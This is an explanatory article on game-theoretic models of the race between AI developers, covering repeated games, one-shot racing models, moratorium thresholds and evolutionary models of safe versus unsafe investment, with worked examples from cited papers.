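# The AI race as a repeated game and the incentives toward unsafe capability investment

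## Game theory needed to follow a model of the AI race

In the AI race, developers of advanced artificial intelligence compete to build more capable systems than their rivals. Economists and political scientists study the race with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. They use it to study why a developer that fears an unsafe system would still pay to build faster. Even a careful developer may do so because it expects a rival to press ahead if it slows down, as Fudenberg and Koh observe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

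A developer is racing when it develops capability as fast as it can, and pacing when it goes no faster than safety work and institutions can keep up with. Unsafe capability investment is spending or effort that advances what AI systems can do faster than the developer can make them safe. By this definition, a billion dollars spent on computing power is unsafe only if safety work lags behind the capability it buys.

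The developers may be firms or states. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models states directly. Firms are the simpler case to start with because profit is an obvious measure of their rewards.

### One round

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player in every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for that player. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose at the same time between "careful", which means pacing, and "fast", which means unsafe capability investment. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

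| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best reply is the choice that earns A the most, given what B does. If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Being fast is A's best reply whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and earn 1 each.

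That outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both developers would prefer mutual care, which gives them 3 each. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, although both would be better off if both kept silent. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in well-known work on the game in the 1980s.

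Talking does not help much here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A would earn more by going fast even if it were certain of B's good intentions.

Trust becomes decisive if going fast alone brings 2 instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged. The payoff might be lower because a developer that rushes ahead is likely to damage its own business.

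| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each player does best by matching the other's choice of care or speed. This game is called a stag hunt, after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It has two Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the careful one. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to be careful. If that probability is p, care earns A 3p on average and speed earns 2p + (1 − p), so care is at least as good as speed when p is at least one half. The threshold rises to 75% in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia gives as typical, where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

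Whether the AI race resembles either table is disputed, but the tables show what would have to change for companies to act differently. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five things that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is confidence that others will cooperate, which is p in the stag hunt. The other four correspond to the four payoffs: a higher payoff when both companies are careful (the 3), a smaller loss from being careful alone (the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 5), and a lower payoff when both move fast (the 1).

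### Many rounds

Developers train and release one system after another, and each can see something of what its rivals did last time. A repeated game represents this by having the same players play the same game, called the stage game, repeatedly. A strategy specifies a player's choice after every possible history of play, so it can include punishment. For example, B can be careful for as long as A is and go fast if A does.

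The effect of a threat of later punishment depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth 0.81. A payoff of 1 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. A low δ can reflect impatience or doubt that there will be a next round, since a 90% chance of receiving 1 is also worth 0.9 on average. When both apply, δ is the weight due to impatience multiplied by the probability of a next round.

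The outcome depends heavily on whether the players know when the game will end. Suppose A and B know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round ten, neither can be punished later, so both go fast. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they have no reason to be careful then in the hope of a reward in round ten, and they go fast in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Swistak (2025) states in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a game whose length is common knowledge has a single inefficient equilibrium, just as the one-round game does. Developers who expected one decisive prize to settle their race at a known date would face the same problem.

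Real people follow this reasoning less strictly. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times. The theory predicts that both players would defect in every round, but they did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The unravelling argument requires each player to be sure that the other will reason all the way back from the last round, and to stay sure even after the other has cooperated for many rounds.

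When no round is known to be the last, the argument has nowhere to start, and threats can work. The simplest is grim trigger: be careful until a player has gone fast once, then go fast forever. Suppose that B follows this strategy and A is deciding whether to break ranks. If A stays careful, it earns 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If A goes fast, it earns 5 now and then 1 in every later round, because B will be fast from then on and A's best reply is to be fast as well:

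5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Going fast therefore gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every round afterwards. Those later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. They are at least as large as the gain when δ is at least 1 − δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a player gains from defecting in the round in which it defects. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from defecting unpunished and the payoff from mutual speed. At δ = 0.6, staying careful is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, so a player does better by staying careful. At δ = 0.4, the values are 5 and about 5.7, so it does better by defecting.

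Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work through this same example in *Discounted Repeated Games*, then raise the temptation payoff from 5 to 10. This raises the threshold to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9, or about 0.78. When the reward for getting ahead is larger, players must be more patient to sustain cooperation, even if the danger and the punishment stay the same.

How easily developers meet a threshold of 0.5 depends on how long a round lasts, which here is the time rivals need to notice a defection and respond. If they need a year, a developer would defect only if it valued next year's dollar at less than 50 cents, which is extreme. If they need five years, the same threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 15% a year, which investors in a risky venture might well demand. With a temptation payoff of 10 and a five-year delay, developers will keep taking care only if they discount the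 future by no more than about 5% a year.

The threat must also be believable. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that a player would not want to carry out. Game theorists therefore often require subgame perfection, which means that the strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories the players never expect to see. Grim trigger meets this requirement because once both developers have turned to speed forever, neither gains by being careful alone.

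The strategy passes the test only if a player also turns to speed after its own defection. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, shows that a version in which each player punishes only the other's defections fails. Suppose B has just defected. Under that version, B should return to care because A has never broken the rule, but B would then earn 0 in the round when A retaliates. B would do better to stay fast and earn 1.

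Slantchev also examines a strategy that answers each defection with a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. His payoffs differ slightly from those in the example here, but in both cases the immediate gain from defecting equals the loss in each round of punishment, so his thresholds still apply. One round of punishment never deters a defector, because a loss of 2 in the next round is always worth less than a gain of 2 now. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and longer punishments lower the required δ towards 0.5. Temporary punishment deters less than permanent punishment, but it spares developers a permanent race after a single lapse or misunderstanding.

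This shows only that lasting care is possible between selfish players. Under a family of results known as the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more on average than it could secure against the others' worst behaviour. In the example, each developer can always secure 1 by going fast. Patient developers can therefore sustain permanent care, which gives each of them 3 per round. They can also sustain mutual care in one round out of four and mutual speed in the rest, which gives each an average of 1.5. Mutual speed in every round remains an equilibrium however patient they are. The theory does not determine which of these outcomes will occur, so predicting what AI developers will do requires other information, such as what they expect of one another.

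### Leads, disasters and outsiders

Every round of a plain repeated game begins with the same payoff table, but in an AI race a developer that went fast last year starts this year ahead. Stafford and Trager object that earlier models of arms races leave out the stocks of arms or knowledge that persist from one period to the next. A model that includes these stocks needs a state, which is a record of everything about the present situation that affects future payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the state consists of both firms' capabilities and the safety threshold, the highest capability that developers can reach at a given date without risk of disaster.

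When a game has a state, players can base their choices on it and ignore how they reached it. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that depend only on the current state, such as the size of the lead, and in which no player can gain by deviating, whatever the state. Maskin and Tirole sum up the idea as "bygones are bygones" in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (2001). They defend it partly for its simplicity and partly because it often leaves only a few equilibria where there were many, which is the problem the folk theorem raises.

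Restricting the analysis to Markov strategies excludes grim trigger, which depends on remembering a past defection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, nothing changes between rounds except the players' memories, so the only Markov perfect equilibrium is to go fast forever. Stafford and Trager therefore warn that a model confined to such equilibria cannot be used to examine agreements that players enforce by threatening to punish. The restriction matters less in a race, because a developer that defects by speeding up moves ahead, and its rival can respond to that lead without remembering the defection.

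A race can also end in disaster, and modellers describe that danger with a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard of 5% a year leaves about a 61% chance of getting through ten years safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and stays the same or rises as the distance grows. It depends on how capable the leading system is, not on how fast firms are advancing, so a pause does not remove the danger at once. If development pauses when the leader is two units above a threshold that rises by half a unit a year, the hazard takes four years to return to zero.

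Under grim trigger, the risk of disaster can make care harder or easier to sustain, depending on what causes the disaster. Suppose first that after every round there is a 50% chance that something beyond the developers' control ends the game. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 then gives the next round a weight of only 0.45. This is below the 0.5 needed to sustain care, so the developer does better by going fast and taking the profit now. Suppose instead that the same chance arises only after a round in which at least one developer went fast. Going fast then puts all later profits at risk, which gives developers a reason to hold back, and the discount factor needed to sustain care falls from 0.5 to about 0.43.

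Who suffers the disaster also matters. Private risk falls only on the developer that took it, as when a faulty product ruins the firm that sold it, while shared risk falls on every developer, whoever caused it. Stafford and Trager contrast their own model, in which one player's failures affect the others, with an earlier one in which a kind of natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. Risk is also shared in a race model that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), every firm in that model receives a payoff of 0 if disaster strikes.

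A developer can avoid a private risk by being careful, but when the risk is shared, care protects it only to the extent that its rivals are careful too. The developer in second place has the least reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the leader's capability, so a trailing firm adds no danger by speeding up until it catches the leader, and removes none by slowing down.

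Even shared risk covers only harm to the developers, but a disaster could also harm people who have no stake in any AI firm. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who had no part in a decision, which the decider therefore does not count. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) lists investment decisions as a source of externalities, along with consumption and production. In the worked example, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 that expects permanent care values its whole future at 30, so that is the most it can lose in a disaster, however much everyone else loses.

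One way to show this omission is to give humanity its own payoff. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) does this for a race to artificial general intelligence, ranking the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for each party. The outcome where both developers take care ranks 4 for humanity but only 3 for each developer, because each would prefer to be the only one going fast. These rankings are assumptions, but they show how each developer can choose sensibly given its own preferences and the two can still leave everyone else with their worst outcome. Fudenberg and Koh leave social losses out of their firms' payoffs, but note that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they took some of those losses into account.

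## Races for a single decisive prize

A developer that counts only its own losses still has a reason to be careful, because a disaster would destroy the prize it is racing for. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) analyzes how far this restrains developers when the first to build a powerful AI wins the race outright. The paper began the formal literature on the AI race. In its model, each developer chooses its level of safety once, one developer wins, and the game ends. Several later models change the payoffs or the choices but keep this one-shot form.

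### How much safety a race leaves

The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

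A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival wins safely, a team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities run from 0 to 0.5 and a small one if they run from 0 to 10.

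Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/µ. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That happens with probability 1/n, so the cut costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

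s = µ/(en), or complete safety if this exceeds 1

Adding a team doesn't change what each team gains by reducing its precautions, but it lowers the expected harm from doing so, because only the winner's precautions matter and each team is less likely to win. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk. A weak team will win only if every rival is weaker still, so its lack of precautions seldom leads to disaster.

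When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

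Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The other patterns have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both µ and e are low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

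The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) instead models the chance of winning as rising gradually with the lead. Learning about a rival then has two effects. Developers cut corners if they discover that they are close, and compete less if they discover that they are far apart. When a small lead nearly guarantees a win, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When luck matters more, the second effect is stronger and public knowledge is usually safer.

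Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. This is because losers tend to be the weaker developers, who take the fewest precautions, and because each side relies on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

### More competitors

The number of competitors matters for a different reason in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to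 be catastrophic.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of adding labs. In the model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching that level earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

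| Number of labs | Share of computing power in capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In these calculations, the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given common speed, so the whole increase comes from incentives. With more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates. If each additional lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down in response, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan computes, from one lab to five.

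The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The calculation shows how strongly the number of rivals could affect risk if those assumptions held.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

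Competition can also destroy the value of the prize without ending the race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms have sacrificed so much safety that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet they keep racing. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

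Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, a catastrophe is worth −150 to every firm, and there is a 50% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25 on average, and losing to a rival is worth −75. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0, but a firm that expects a rival to build it would rather win. Bueno de Mesquita infers that executives who ask for industry-wide rules while investing billions may be acting in their firms' interests, since common rules would relieve the pressure on each firm to race.

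The same example suggests why one firm's restraint might spread. If a rival becomes more careful and its risk of catastrophe falls to 20%, losing to that rival means an expected loss of 30 instead of 75, so the firm has much less reason to beat it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors slow down in response. The commitment has to be credible, since a rival that doubts it still expects to face a fast competitor.

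Gan finds that when one of N equally matched labs slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. The condition always holds for two labs, but the prize must be more than three times the retained value for three labs and more than eight times for four. Even when rivals slow down, they do so by less than the first lab, so one lab's restraint removes much less risk than a rule that binds them all.

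Limiting firms' resources can also backfire. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when the number is above it. When there are few firms, a limit on computing power would therefore slow development but leave less for safety. Dziuda accordingly suggests that governments might combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

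### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that a larger catastrophe would not deter the racers at all. Two players are about to be able to deploy AGI, and each must decide whether to go first. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of building it, D the damage that a catastrophe does to each player, and S the share of V that goes to the player who comes second. The two payoffs are:

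Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in the payoffs for both going first and following, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better than following whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the disaster. But going first is profitable only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it.

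With π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 100 and S = 0 (the second player gets nothing), players deploy once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment is profitable only when V exceeds 37.5. At V = 30, leading is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and following is worth −20. If the damage were ten times as large, the lower threshold would stay at 12.5 and the upper one would rise to 262.5. In the original example, a planner who counted the damage to both players would wait until V reached 62.5.

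A player has more reason to race if it thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts those chances at 80% and 70%, the value of going first rises by D × (0.8 − 0.7), or 10. This equals the whole cost of building AGI, so the player would deploy it at any positive V. In this version, a worse catastrophe gives a player who distrusts its rival more reason to hurry.

Tan considers two remedies. One is a liability that only the player who deploys an unsafe system pays. A liability of 2D would close the region. Tan concedes that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, but smaller liabilities would still raise the threshold for deployment. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of V raises the threshold from 12.5 to the planner's 62.5.

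The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the follower's rival would deploy immediately, with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival would also wait, neither player would suffer the damage yet, and both could use the time to make AGI safer. In nuclear deterrence, which Tan uses as a comparison, holding back from a first strike preserves peace, so greater potential damage does discourage an attack. Tan defends his assumption by describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts this with a model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built for RAND, a policy research organisation. In that model, players choose before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of going first.

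### When self-interest favours a moratorium

If both players can pause, the size of the catastrophe matters again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and joining a moratorium. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If a state pauses and still wins, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing.

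Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, so W = 1. If only one of them races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82% under the paper's setting for low technological uncertainty. Its average payoffs are then as follows:

| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
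| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at C = 1. It becomes a stag hunt when C reaches about 1.6, and from about 8.9 a state does best to pause even if its rival races. A moratorium between equals is therefore stable without punishment once each state thinks losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Until C reaches about 8.9, however, mutual racing is also stable, so the states need enough trust in each other to choose the moratorium.

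When one state is ahead, the two states have different thresholds for pausing. If the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states paused, it prefers to pause once C reaches about 1, even if its rival races. The trailing state will not join a moratorium until C reaches about 3.7. Between those two values, the leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it.

These thresholds rest on an assumption that favors the moratorium. If both states pause, one still wins and its superintelligence is certain to be safe, so they lose nothing by pausing. If a real moratorium postponed the benefits for decades or left some danger behind, each state would have to fear a catastrophe more before it agreed to pause. The states must also believe that C is high, and whether developers and governments misjudge the risk is a separate dispute.

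### If the prize is less than decisive

A prize is not decisive if the leader can still lose, because rivals catch up or customers switch, or if the loser can still do well.

In Gan's model, a lead is far from decisive. A lab three months ahead of two level rivals has about a 39% chance of winning the prize, up from 33% if all three were level, and a lab a year ahead has a 55% chance. Even so, the three labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a head start mattered half as much, they would put in 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If a head start did not matter at all, the probability would be 12%. A rule that set the best common pace for the labs would lower it to 6%.

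Gan's model shows only that small advantages can support a dangerous race, because Gan chose the value of a head start to make the model reproduce the assumed level of racing. If the period of rapid progress lasted less than about 13 months, no value of a head start would reproduce that level.

Reducing the gap between winner and loser has a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having every firm pledge to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledged half the prize and valued the donations as highly as their own profits, maximum enmity would have the same effect as e = 0.5. For two firms that know each other's capabilities, the risk in the earlier table would fall from 42% to 23%. In the moratorium model, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and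 5.9.

A weaker prize can lead to too little early deployment instead of too much. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can deploy an AI system immediately or test it first. The first to deploy gains a larger share of the market but not all of it, and a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe. Competition may push both firms to deploy too early. But when their technologies are similar and testing is unreliable, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from the result, so fewer firms deploy early than would maximise their joint profits. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from a race to too little early deployment, and finally to a point where neither firm would deploy early even if they coordinated.

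It is uncertain how decisive the real prize will be. Choi and colleagues list several ways an early lead could grow: users supply data that improves the product, better models help to build their successors, and customers find it costly to switch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefit of winning may be overestimated, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A separate RAND report warns that governments may overreact to temporary leads or underestimate the conditions that make a lead last.

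A weaker prize therefore reduces the incentive to hurry but does not remove it, and competitors can sustain cooperation with less fear of catastrophe. The claim that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous is less robust, because the effect can reverse when small leads no longer decide the outcome.

### What a single choice leaves out

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* earn nothing until one of them wins. Gan's labs serve customers throughout the race, but their payoffs exclude the revenue, so they give up no income when they move computing power from customers to research. Real developers sell each new model while they build the next. They can profit from a capability gain even if it brings them no closer to a final victory, and a developer that comes second can collect revenue for years.

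One-shot models also leave out most of what developers learn and do during a race. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams that gradually lower their safety in response to one another, but they calculate only where this process ends. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause only until the extra safety from waiting was worth less than the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would calm a race while rivals were far from deployment but set off a sprint when one of them came close. The equations in the last two papers compare payoffs at a single decision, so they do not model either sequence.

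Labs in a one-shot race also cannot punish a rival for breaking an agreement. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the best common pace would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. The others could not respond by speeding up too, because every lab has already fixed its research share for the whole race.

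## Races that pay in every round

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built the first model of the AI race as a repeated game, in which developers can respond to their rivals and earn money before anyone wins. The developers compete over many rounds to reach supremacy in some domain of AI. In each round, a developer sells the products it has built so far and either follows safety precautions (Safe) or skips them to move faster (Unsafe). Choosing Unsafe is a simple form of unsafe capability investment.

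The outcome depends on how the final prize compares with the income earned along the way. When the prize is worth far more, developers abandon safety over a wide range of risks, and the threat of retaliation hardly restrains them. When the income is worth more, they usually keep developing safely, sometimes even where they would all earn more by not doing so.

### Payoffs in one round

The model has seven parameters. The values below are the ones Han and colleagues use in most of their examples.

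| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Market benefit that the developers share in each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of following safety precautions for one round | 1 |
| s | Speed of an Unsafe developer, when a Safe one has speed 1 | 1.5 |
| W | Number of rounds a Safe developer needs to reach supremacy | 100 (near) or 1,000,000 (far) |
| B | Final prize for reaching supremacy first | 10,000 |
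| p_r | Chance that a developer that is Unsafe in every round has a setback and loses all it has earned | Varies |
| p_fo | Chance in each round that an Unsafe developer's shortcuts come to light and it earns nothing in that round | Varies |

Two developers divide the market in proportion to their speeds, so an Unsafe developer facing a Safe one takes s/(s + 1) of it, or 60%. If its shortcuts are discovered, customers reject its product and the Safe developer takes the whole market. Each cell below gives the average payoff in one round to the developer named on the left.

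| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 |

Suppose an Unsafe developer has a 10% chance of being detected. Two Safe developers each sell 2 and pay 1 for safety, which leaves each with 1. If one of them switches to Unsafe, it sells 2.4 if undetected and nothing if detected, an average of 2.16. Its Safe rival sells 1.6 if the Unsafe developer is undetected and 4 if it is detected, an average of 0.84 after paying for safety. Two Unsafe developers earn an average of 1.98 each.

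Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in that game, both developers also earn more when both are Unsafe (1.98) than when both are Safe (1), because the market is the same size either way and neither pays for precautions. The payoffs within a round therefore give the developers no reason to choose Safe. Their only reason is the risk of a setback, which grows with the share of rounds in which a developer has been Unsafe. A developer that is Unsafe in half its rounds has a setback with probability p_r/2, and one that is always Safe never has one.

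### Three strategies for the whole race

Han and colleagues compare three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe make the same move every round, whatever the rival does. Conditionally Safe, known in game theory as tit for tat, starts with Safe and then copies its rival's previous move. It retaliates like grim trigger but returns to Safe the round after the rival does.

The first developer to reach supremacy takes the whole prize, and two that arrive together share it. Always Unsafe needs only W/s rounds, about 67 when W is 100, so it beats Always Safe every time. It also beats Conditionally Safe, because it gains half a step in the first round and keeps that lead after its rival speeds up to match it.

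The model's formulas give the following average payoffs per round when the risk of a setback is 60% and the chance of detection is 10%.

| Strategy and rival | Near (W = 100) | Far (W = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against Always Safe | 51.0 | 1.01 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Safe | 60.9 | 0.87 |
| Always Safe against Always Unsafe | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Unsafe | 30.8 | 0.80 |
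| Always Unsafe against Conditionally Safe | 60.8 | 0.80 |
| Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe | 2.0 | 1.98 |

In the near race, the choice between Always Safe and Always Unsafe is a prisoner's dilemma. Always Unsafe is the better reply to either strategy, yet two developers who both play Always Safe earn 51 each, while two who both play Always Unsafe earn only 30.8. In the far race, with the same risk and market, Always Safe is the better reply to either strategy, because the prize is worth only about a hundredth of a unit per round, too little to make up for a 60% chance of losing everything.

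### Copying what has worked

The developers in this model do not work out which strategy is best for them. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study natural selection, with imitation in place of reproduction. A population of 100 developers race one another in pairs. From time to time one of them compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

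1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other developer earns and β is how strongly earnings influence the choice. With β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns the same with a probability of 50%. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The model then gives the share of time that the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

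Suppose all 100 developers in the near race above play Always Safe and earn 51 each. One tries Always Unsafe and earns 60.9, so others copy it. As the strategy spreads, its users meet one another more often, and their earnings fall towards 30.8. A developer with foresight might anticipate this, but an imitator sees only that Unsafe developers have been earning more than Safe ones, which remains true throughout the decline.

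Han and colleagues predict which of two strategies will usually displace the other by finding the risk-dominant one, which earns more against a rival equally likely to use either. Against such a rival in the near race, Always Unsafe earns an average of 45.8 and Always Safe earns 25.9. In the far race, Always Unsafe averages 0.83 and Always Safe 0.92, and imitation leads towards safety.

### When supremacy is near

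Han and colleagues call supremacy near when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the market benefit, b. With their values, the two are equal at 2,500 rounds. By this definition, supremacy can be near even in a race that lasts for decades, if the prize is large enough.

In a near race, market income hardly matters, and two simple thresholds describe the outcome. Two Always Safe developers earn about B/(2W) per round, and two Always Unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r)sB/(2W). Safety is therefore better for both when

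p_r > 1 − 1/s

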